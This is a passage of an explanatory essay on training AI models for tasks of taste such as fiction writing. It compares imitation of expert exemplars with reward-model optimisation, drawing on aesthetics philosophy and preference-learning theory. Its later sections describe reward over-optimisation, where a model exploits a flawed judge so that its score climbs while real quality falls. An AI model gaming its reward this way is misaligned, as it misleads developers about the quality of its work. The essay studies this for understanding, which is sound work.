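# Training AI on tasks of taste: why aesthetic quality is hard to specify, and whether imitating expert examples beats optimising a judge's score

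## Two ways to train a model for a task of taste

In a taste-driven task, such as writing a story or poem or making a picture, people judge the result by its aesthetic quality, and no procedure can check whether it is right. Developers have two main ways to train a language model or image generator for such a task. They can train the model to imitate finished work by experts, or they can have a judge score the model's own work and adjust the model so that high-scoring work becomes more likely.

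In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models and 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write pieces of fiction of at most 450 words. Each piece had to imitate the style of a given author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, and follow instructions about what happens in it. Many very different passages would meet these instructions, and some would be much better than others.

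There are 25 prime numbers below 100, so a program can check a model's answer to that question by comparing it with 25 and returning 1 or 0, as many times as training requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, formal logic, games and code with unit tests among the domains that allow this. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The checks can have gaps, since faulty code sometimes passes its tests, but they don't depend on anyone's taste. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no verifier of this kind. A program can confirm that a story stays under 450 words, but not that its ending works.

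### Fine-tuning on exemplars

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole story $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An exemplar is a finished piece of expert work that serves as a training example. Fine-tuning on exemplars (other names are supervised fine-tuning and imitation) adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the exemplars become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for readers trained in statistics:

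$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an exemplar contains the sentence "The kettle had gone quiet", and the model, given the first four words, assigns a probability of 0.60 to "cold" and 0.05 to "quiet". The loss at that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to make "quiet" more likely, and when its probability reaches 0.20, the loss has fallen to 1.6. The same thing happens at every token of every exemplar. Fine-tuning on exemplars uses the same loss as pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, but pretraining applies it to an enormous and mixed body of text.

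Published fiction does not come with prompts, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had to create them. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. Each training example paired an instruction to write a given number of words about that content, in the author's style, with the original excerpt. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, and kept the original passages that the human writers had to emulate out of the training data.

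Such an example does not show the model why the writing is good. The loss depends on which token came next, not on whether the choice of "quiet" made the sentence work or was an accident that any editor would have let pass. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made this criticism of models that summarise text. They wrote that the likelihood loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as picking the other of two synonyms. They added that it pushes the model to give probability to every example in the set, including weak ones. The model also sees no stories marked as bad, so it can learn a standard of quality only through the choice of examples.

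Despite that limit, imitation has the advantage that nobody has to put the standard into words. An editor who cannot explain why Marilynne Robinson's sentences work can still add her novels to the training set. The training signal is also dense, since a 450-word example supplies several hundred targets, one for each token.

Training a model on examples changes its parameters, whereas putting examples in a prompt does not. The two are easy to confuse because both involve giving the model examples, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, noted that a user can ask for a frog story directly or paste in two frog stories and let the model produce a third. The pasted stories affect only that conversation. When Chakrabarty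 and colleagues prompted the models, for example, they gave them the same material as the human writers: 20 sample excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and the content of the passage. When they fine-tuned a model, they trained it on the author's complete works.

### Score optimisation

Score optimisation trains a model to produce outputs that a judge rates highly, where a judge is any system that scores or ranks outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of its use on "complex tasks defined only by human judgment". In one task, which was close to a matter of taste, the model received a few dozen tokens from a book and added 24 more, and people picked the most vividly descriptive of four continuations.

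First, the model writes two or more versions of the 450-word story from the same prompt, and readers say which they prefer. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Ouyang and colleagues had paid labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which is a judge trained on recorded human preferences or scores. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a text. To link these numbers to readers' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

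$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If story A has a reward of 2 and story B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Training uses readers' choices to fit the rewards. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reader's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, in which case the update narrows the gap between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues stress that only gaps matter, so rewards of 102 and 101 would fit the data as well as 2 and 1. The formula also assumes that one number per text is enough to account for readers' choices.

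With the reward model in place, the language model writes new stories and the reward model scores them. A trained judge is useful here because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people will ever provide. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of one hobbyist-scale attempt with poems and folk tunes, centres its explanation on this problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models for their style tasks on as few as 5,000 human choices, and ran two million sampled continuations through training. Once the stories are scored, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the outputs that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so, while limiting the size of each change. A 450-word story gets a single score for the whole text, with no indication of which paragraph earned it.

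Left to itself this process can carry the model a long way from ordinary prose, into texts unlike any that the reward model saw during its own training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Say $\beta$ is 0.1. A story that the judge scores at 2.0, and whose log-probability has risen by 15 since the start, ends up with 0.5. A story scored at 1.5 whose log-probability has risen by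 only 2 ends up with 1.3, and so the second story wins.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second effect guards against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so even in that early case the judge's score covered only part of what makes writing good.

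### Other judges and shorter routes

A judge can give its verdict as text instead of a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of this kind for creative writing. Some answer directly with "A" or "B", and others first write out a chain of reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes another trained judge for stories that states its reasons. A prompted judge needs no special training. The developer gives a general language model two stories and asks which is better. This is cheap and quick to set up, and it relies on whatever taste the general model already has.

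Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A rubric for the 450-word story might cover whether the point of view stays consistent, whether the dialogue distinguishes the characters, and whether the prose avoids stock phrases. The judge grades each item, and the developer combines the grades into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, presents them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. Its examples include Writing-Zero, which trains a judge to compare pieces of creative writing using stated writing principles, and ACE-RL, which generates a new set of criteria for each long-form writing instruction.

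Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known solution to the penalised problem above. The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a text about 7.4 times likelier relative to its rivals than it was at the start. Turn this around, and the reward of a text follows from how far its probability has moved. The rescaling factor is the same for any two texts written from one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly, with $y_w$ the preferred text and $y_l$ the rejected one:

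$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each update favours the preferred story over the rejected one, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training simpler and more stable. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of human preferences. Raychev and colleagues used an online version, in which the current model keeps writing new pairs of stories and a judge ranks them.

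Best-of-n selection is simpler still, and involves no training by itself. The model writes n stories, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. A developer can also train the model on the top-scoring stories. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure in which a person critiques an output, the model drafts several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the critique, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen revisions. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the model wrote the examples and a scorer chose them. When comparing imitation of experts with optimisation of a score, the source of the examples matters more than the type of loss. Some methods deliberately combine the two approaches. Adversarial imitation, for example, trains a discriminator to tell the model's output from the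 expert's, and rewards the model for output that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

### What each method asks of an expert

Fine-tuning on exemplars requires finished work from an expert, whereas score optimisation requires an opinion of someone else's work, in the form of a ranking, score, critique or list of criteria. The usual argument for opinions is that they are easier to get. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Liu and colleagues list creativity among the qualities that a single "correct" response can hardly capture, and note that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

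Chakrabarty and colleagues paid a writer 75 dollars for one excerpt of up to 450 words, and the same sum for judging the quality of ten pairs of excerpts, with a few sentences explaining each choice. One judgement therefore cost a tenth as much as one exemplar. But a bare preference between two stories carries only one bit of information, while a model can learn from every token of an exemplar. Most of the exemplars for fiction also exist already, and the researchers bought books for their training set instead of commissioning new writing. Whether developers may train on such books without the authors' permission is the subject of many lawsuits. The argument from cost is weaker for literature than for tasks where nobody has yet produced work worth imitating.

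A reader who compares two of the model's own stories can flag a habit that spoils one of them, which an expert example doesn't do. But if both stories are mediocre, the reader's preference only identifies the better one, while an expert example can show the model a kind of writing it would not have produced on its own.

This leaves the questions of why aesthetic quality is so hard to put into a score, and whether a model produces better work when it imitates expert examples or when it optimises a judge's score. The first question is both practical and philosophical. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by someone who trains language models, argues that style gets less attention in training partly because it is harder to measure than other goals, and that many users probably disagree about what good writing is. Philosophers have long argued over whether taste follows rules. On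 the second question, mathematical theory gives some predictions about where each training method leads. The empirical evidence comes from tests of judges against readers' choices, training experiments on stories and images, and the record of released models. Who the reader is matters throughout, because "better" may not mean the same thing to expert readers, who have professional or graduate training in the art, and general readers, who do not.

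## Why aesthetic judgement is hard to turn into rules or a single score

A developer who wants to score stories could start by listing the features that make a story good. The British philosopher Frank Sibley made the best-known argument against such lists in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959).

### Sibley's argument

Sibley divided remarks about art into non-aesthetic and aesthetic ones. Anyone with normal eyesight, hearing and intelligence can confirm a non-aesthetic remark, such as that a novel has many characters or that a painting uses pale colours. Seeing that a poem is tightly knit, or that a character never comes to life, also takes taste, by which he meant an ability to notice things, not a set of likings. His examples of aesthetic terms include "balanced", "delicate", "moving" and "trite".

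Sibley held that aesthetic qualities always depend on non-aesthetic features, but that nobody can infer the qualities from those features. A vase can be delicate because of its colour and curve, and a critic who finds a painting unbalanced can point to the bright figures on the left. But however fully someone describes the vase in non-aesthetic terms, a person who has not seen it can still doubt that it is delicate.

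Many ordinary words also lack strict definitions, so Sibley had to explain what makes aesthetic terms different. "Intelligent" cannot be defined as strictly as "square", but the evidence for it adds up. Skill at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and with enough such evidence nobody can deny it. The legal concept of a contract is defeasible, which means that it allows for exceptions. Offer and acceptance make a contract unless there is fraud, duress or something similar, but a lawyer who learns that no exception applies can still conclude that there is a contract. Sibley argued that "delicate" does not allow even this inference. A vase may be pale, slim and gently curved, with no sharp angles or harsh colours, and still be insipid rather than delicate.

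Aesthetic judgement is hard to turn into rules partly because similar qualities share features. Pale colour and slimness are equally typical of delicate things and anaemic ones. The same feature can also have opposite effects, as when regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley argues that more precise description doesn't help, because the exact shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. The quality depends on a particular combination of features, and a small change can destroy it.

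He allowed some exceptions. Rules can exclude some aesthetic terms, since a painting that consists of a few pale bars on a fawn background cannot be garish. Thinner glassware is also often more delicate. A developer can use rules that exclude as a filter, for instance to reject a text that repeats one sentence throughout. Texts that pass may still be dull, and someone could probably write an experimental piece that the filter would wrongly reject.

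### Do critics have principles after all?

Critics do give reasons that sound general, and several philosophers have defended general principles against Sibley and against Arnold Isenberg, who made a similar argument in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes two of these defences. Stephen Davies tied each principle to a type of work, so that a property might improve every Hollywood Western without improving a symphony. The encyclopedia objects that narrowing the category reduces the number of counterexamples but may not eliminate them. John Bender proposed that works with a certain property tend to be better for having it, a claim that one counterexample cannot refute. But critics don't talk about works in this way, and calling a novel "very probably good" would suggest that the critic had not read it.

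Under both proposals, a critic would have to learn her principles by observing which works are good. She must therefore already be able to judge works without the principles, and the principles cannot be more reliable than those earlier judgements.

This is a good objection to a theory of how critics judge, but a much weaker one to a developer's attempt to save labour. Readers can judge a few thousand stories, someone can extract the tendencies in their judgements, and a program can apply them to a million more. For many purposes, the resulting score only has to rank the better story higher most of the time.

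Bender's tendencies are harder to rely on for training, because they hold among works that people have written, and a model trained to raise a score may produce texts with more of the favoured property than is usual. Suppose vivid similes improve most of the stories that contain them. A story with a simile in every sentence would then get top marks from a rubric that counts similes, but it would be exhausting to read.

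Sibley later accepted a different sort of general reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that grace, balance and comedy are inherently positive qualities. "It is good because it is comical" makes sense without further explanation, unlike "it is good because it lasts twelve minutes". He still thought that comic elements could damage a particular work, and that no rule about non-aesthetic features could establish that something is comic.

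### Counting exclamation marks

A rubric can therefore list non-aesthetic features, which anyone can check, or aesthetic qualities, which require taste to judge. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, a March 2026 newsletter post that accompanied her essay in The Atlantic, the journalist Jasmine Sun gave an extreme example of a checkable rubric. She had talked to a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, whose job involved counting exclamation marks to grade tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality". Exclamation marks are easy to count, but grading tone from the count requires the kind of rule that Sibley rejected, because five of them may seem hysterical in one story and be a good joke in another.

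Sun sees three obstacles to good writing by language models: good writing is hard to evaluate, it requires experience of real life, and it is not a business priority, so other training goals get in the way. She came to think that evaluation may be the easiest of these to overcome, because AI companies could pay people with better taste to write the rubrics. Her example is a 2023 paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who had literary agents, professors and students from creative writing programmes develop 14 criteria for short stories of the kind The New Yorker publishes. The criteria include whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate, and whether its world is believable to the senses.

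These criteria are a much better guide than exclamation marks, but they are full of aesthetic terms. Applying "appropriate" takes as much taste as applying "delicate". A judge using the criteria knows what to look for but still needs taste to decide whether it is there.

Sun reports that human experts agreed closely when they graded stories by these criteria. She says language-model judges did too, although the abstract of the 2023 paper reports that no model's assessments correlated positively with the experts'. She has also written a custom rubric that Claude, Anthropic's language model, uses to comment on her drafts, and she considers its comments as good as those of many human editors she has had. This is one writer's opinion of her own tool, but it suggests that much of the present trouble comes from careless rubrics. Even so, a rubric that works well for editing may be too weak to optimise,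 because a writer can ignore a bad comment but a model in training learns from every bad grade.

### Qualified judges and unspoken knowledge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the trouble with words like "appropriate" in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He observed that all critics applaud elegance and simplicity in writing and condemn affectation, because the words themselves express praise or blame. But when the same critics discuss a particular poem, they turn out to have meant different things by those words.

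Hume believed in rules of art, which he took to be general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods. But his standard of taste was the joint verdict of qualified critics, people with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works, and freed themselves of prejudice.

Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both praise it, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Critics of a short story have no such physical evidence to settle a dispute. Hume realised this, and relied on general rules instead. If an opponent already accepts a principle from other examples, a critic can use it to make him see a beauty or a flaw that he has missed. Windsor (2023)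 also reads Hume's essay this way, arguing that the standard of taste does not consist of rules, but that rules help to establish whose taste is more delicate. Windsor is answering the charge that Hume argued in a circle, defining good art by good judges and good judges by their ability to recognise good art.

A developer who follows Hume specifies who should judge a work, but not what reasons they should use. Rules can still help to choose the judges. For example, the developer could plant a flaw in a story, such as a slip in point of view, and see which readers find it. This would test attention to detail, which is only one of the abilities Hume required. Hiring judges by their credentials is easier, but it assumes that people with relevant degrees have good taste.

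A qualified judge may also be unable to state her reasons. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and gave riding a bicycle as an example. He added that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance and still ride. By the same reasoning, an excellent editor could write down criteria that misdescribe her own judgement, and a developer who trained a model on them would be training it on her mistake.

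Polanyi, in a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, described how an apprentice learns the rules of an art, including ones the master does not explicitly know, by watching and imitating the master. This is the best philosophical case for training on expert examples. The comparison is imperfect because the apprentice watches the master work, while a model trained on published novels gets none of the discarded drafts. Polanyi also did not show that unspoken rules must remain unspoken, and Sun turned at least some of her unspoken editing practice into written instructions.

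### A judge that learns from examples

Sibley's argument is an objection to written criteria made up of checkable features. A reward model doesn't need written criteria, because developers fit it to readers' choices, whatever the readers' reasons.

Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* describes a man who resembles such a judge. He has no taste and wants to hide it, so he studies which objects people call delicate, works out some generalisations, and often says the right thing. Sibley objected that this man is only guessing and has not begun to grasp what delicacy is, and that a slight change in an object could upset his calculations at any time.

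Developers can set aside the complaint about understanding because they need only correct verdicts, and Sibley's premises allow for these. If aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, some function could turn the words of a text into a number that matches a given reader's judgements in a given setting, even if nobody could write it down as a list of conditions.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. It collects pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, in which one story received clearly more votes than the other. A simple linear model of features that people can name, such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone, picked the winner in 61.2% of pairs it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. The best reward models, fitted to the texts themselves, reached 78%. The comparison is rough because the linear model was small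 and could only add features up, which is also a weakness of rubrics that add up separate grades.

Sibley's warning about slight changes is more serious. A judge's mistakes about such changes may not matter much when it ranks stories that people wrote without knowing about the judge, but they can lead to over-optimisation when a model is trained to raise the judge's score.

A fitted judge also has to learn when a feature helps and when it hurts. Twenty yes-or-no features of a story, such as whether it has a first-person narrator or ends on a line of dialogue, combine in $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million, far more than the 43,827 pairs in the LitBench training set. A neural network need not see every combination, because it generalises from similar cases, but in matters of taste similar cases can differ greatly in quality. Sibley remarked that a failed and a successful picture in the manner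 of Degas may be more alike, in their non-aesthetic features, than either is like a successful Fragonard.

Long works are even harder to judge. The last page of a novel may succeed because of a remark in the second chapter, and a judge has to connect the two. Fein and colleagues excluded stories of more than 2,048 tokens, and their test stories average 550 words, so a judge's accuracy on them doesn't show how accurate it would be on novels.

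Some aesthetic qualities also depend on facts outside the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example by Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that makes "guernicas", works that share the colours and shapes of Picasso's Guernica but have surfaces moulded like relief maps. People used to these works might find Picasso's flat version cold or lifeless, while others find it violent. Walton argued that "violent" is the correct judgement, because Picasso meant to make a painting and his society had an established category of paintings. Similarly, a judge that sees only the text of a story has to infer what kind of story it is.

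This matters most when an author breaks a convention on purpose. Hume thought that writers who break the rules please readers despite breaking them. In his view, readers love the Italian poet Ariosto for his clarity and invention, and forgive his incoherent plots. But he conceded that if readers did take pleasure in the supposed faults, the rule that condemned them would be wrong. Critics have since revised their rules in this way. *The Myth of the Aesthetic* takes up the philosopher Berys Gaut's observation that a list of aesthetic properties ought now to include being transgressive and resisting closure. Neither was on Sibley's list, which reflected mid-twentieth-century criticism.

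A reward model fitted to choices from before such a change would probably mark down the works that brought it about. Developers can collect new choices and refit the model, but only once readers have changed their minds. In the LitBench results, a judge trained on stories from before 2023 did work on later ones, but this is a mild test because it covers only one forum and a few years. Exemplars also come from the past, since they are finished works, but a collection of them can at least include books that broke the rules of their day.

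### How far people agree

A developer needs verdicts with some consistency to fit any judge. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced a way to obtain them, the consensual assessment technique. People with experience in a field independently rate the creativity of a set of works, such as poems or collages, relative to one another. They receive no definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, the average serves as the measure. This is close to Hume's joint verdict, with a statistical check added. Fein and colleagues cite Amabile for the finding that expert readers agree strongly when they rank creative prose and poetry, and take this as a sign of a standard of quality that a model could learn.

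High agreement needs careful reading, however, because the usual statistic describes a panel's average and says little about any two of its members. If the ratings of $n$ judges correlate with each other at $r$ on average, the reliability of their mean is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them, the formula gives 0.81, which most researchers would call high. But one judge's ratings would account for just 9% of the variation in another's. A panel's average can therefore be stable even when its members disagree about many individual works.

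Johannes Hönekopp (2006) criticised psychologists for treating high reliability in ratings of facial attractiveness as proof that people share one standard. He separated shared from private taste by having people rate the same faces more than once. If raters generally prefer one face to another, that reflects shared taste. If one rater departs from the others, the departure reflects private taste if it recurs when the faces are rated again, and noise if it doesn't. Across three experiments, private taste influenced judgements about as much as shared taste did.

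Helmut Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to art. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 faces for attractiveness. Private taste made up 75% of taste for the artworks and 40% for the faces. Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and works of art.

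None of these three studies used prose, and abstract art may divide people more than stories do, so the 75% can't be assumed to hold for fiction. The studies asked people what they liked or found attractive, whereas Amabile asked experienced judges what was creative. Two readers can agree that a novel is original and well made even if only one of them enjoyed it. When developers ask readers which story they "prefer", the readers could answer with the one they enjoyed more or the one they think is more creative.

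Better judges would still disagree sometimes. Hume thought that temperament and age produce blameless differences in taste, so that a reader may favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these differences, not because the judges converge. On that reading, averaging the judges' scores discards part of the standard.

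### One score for readers with different tastes

A score fitted to pooled choices cannot distinguish readers who are firmly divided from readers who share a weak preference. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer spare prose and 40% always prefer ornate prose. A developer shows them pairs of stories that differ only in this respect and fits a reward model to their pooled choices. The readers choose spare prose in 60% of the comparisons, so under the Bradley-Terry formula its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer would get the same number if all the readers were nearly indifferent and each chose spare prose three times out of five.

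Without a drift penalty, the model earns the most reward by writing spare prose every time. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training to the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of writing spare prose by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the starting model wrote in each style half the time, the trained model writes spare prose 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 69% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 98% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Under a weak penalty, the model rarely writes ornate prose, although two readers in five prefer it.

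A model that always writes spare prose is behaving correctly by the standard of the score. If 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, a model that knows nothing about its reader gives 60% of them the style they like by always writing spare prose. Writing spare prose 60% of the time and ornate prose 40% of the time would do so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model could please everyone by matching the style to the reader, but a single score for each text contains no information about who is reading. A developer could fit a separate score for each group of readers, or let users ask for the style they want. To discover the groups, the developer has to record who made each choice.

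Averaging readers' ratings can produce a different winner from comparing styles in pairs. Suppose 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, and each reader gives 8 out of 10 to the preferred style, 3 to the other, and 6.5 to a middling style. The middling style wins with an average of 6.5, against 6.0 for spare prose and 5.0 for ornate prose, even though it is no reader's favourite. If the same readers compare the styles in pairs, spare prose wins, because 60% of them rank it first.

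Fine-tuning on exemplars does not favour the majority in this way. If 60% of the training books are spare and 40% are ornate, the likelihood loss is lowest when the model writes in both styles in those proportions.

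## What theory predicts for imitation and for score optimisation

Fine-tuning on exemplars keeps the proportions of its training books because of what the likelihood loss measures. Write $p$ for the distribution that the exemplars come from and $\pi$ for the model's own. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log \pi(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

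The first term, the entropy of the exemplars, depends only on how varied they are, so training can reduce only the second, the KL divergence from the exemplars to the model (the forward KL). This divergence becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a kind of story that the exemplars contain, so a model trained to imitate them has to cover every kind.

### Why one method spreads and the other concentrates

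Score optimisation with a drift penalty reverses the direction. Its ideal result, already familiar from DPO, is a model $\pi^*$ that multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. A few lines of algebra turn the penalised reward into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor, which training does not change. Raising the penalised reward means lowering the KL divergence from the model to $\pi^*$, or the reverse KL. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this also holds when the model cannot reach the ideal. The reverse KL becomes very large when the model writes things that the ideal model almost never would. Leaving something out costs it much less.

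Suppose the target is to write spare stories half the time, ornate stories half the time, and almost never a muddle of the two. A small model that cannot keep the styles apart could either attempt both and produce a muddle one time in five, or write only spare stories.

| | Spare | Ornate | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts both | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
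| Sticks to spare | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Minimising the forward KL selects the model that produces both styles along with some muddled prose, while minimising the reverse KL selects the model that produces no ornate prose.

The direction matters only when a model fails to match its target, and a large language model can certainly write in two styles. Most of its loss of variety therefore comes from the target. Suppose the starting model chooses among ten endings with equal probability, and the judge scores one of them one point higher than the rest. A model that matched the target exactly would choose that ending 23% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 94% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2.

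The formula gives the same result whatever the judge's reason for the extra point. If the ten endings are equally good, the model loses its variety without producing better endings. Endings with equal scores keep their original odds relative to one another, so a judge that always gave equally good endings the same score would preserve the variety among them.

The formula also multiplies existing probabilities, so a text with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero. In practice the limit is tighter, since training can only reinforce stories the model happens to write along the way.

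### What an imperfect judge does to quality

A story can score highly because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. Suppose that true quality and the judge's error are independent, that both follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is their sum. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring of 16 stories raises the judge's score by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

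To find how much of this is quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula. With both averages set to zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so true quality rises by about 1.25. A perfect judge would raise it by 1.77. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the score rises by 3.9 and quality by 0.8. Quality improves slowly as the number of stories grows. With equal variances, choosing the best of 1,000 raises the score by 4.6 and quality by 2.3.

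In this calculation the score exaggerates the improvement, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues observed that it does fall, so some other kind of error must cause the decline. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. The scores from the smaller reward models kept climbing, while the score from the large one rose and then dropped.

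For best-of-n selection, the large judge's score followed a simple curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain was

$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero by $d = a/b$. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

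Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn to reward length itself, even long after extra length has stopped helping. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The story with a simile in every sentence would arise the same way.

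Larger judges and more labels reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the judges did little better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. For a given amount of drift, it brought no measurable gain in quality, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formulas suggest that collecting fresh labels on the model's latest outputs and refitting the judge helps. This should delay the fall, but it does not reduce the ordinary noise in the calculation above.

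The large judge in this experiment is a weak substitute for readers because it is the same type of network as the models trained to imitate it and always gives the same text the same score. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. For stories, that difference may be the larger problem.

A follow-up asks how much optimisation a given number of choices can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound:

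$$\text{gain in quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

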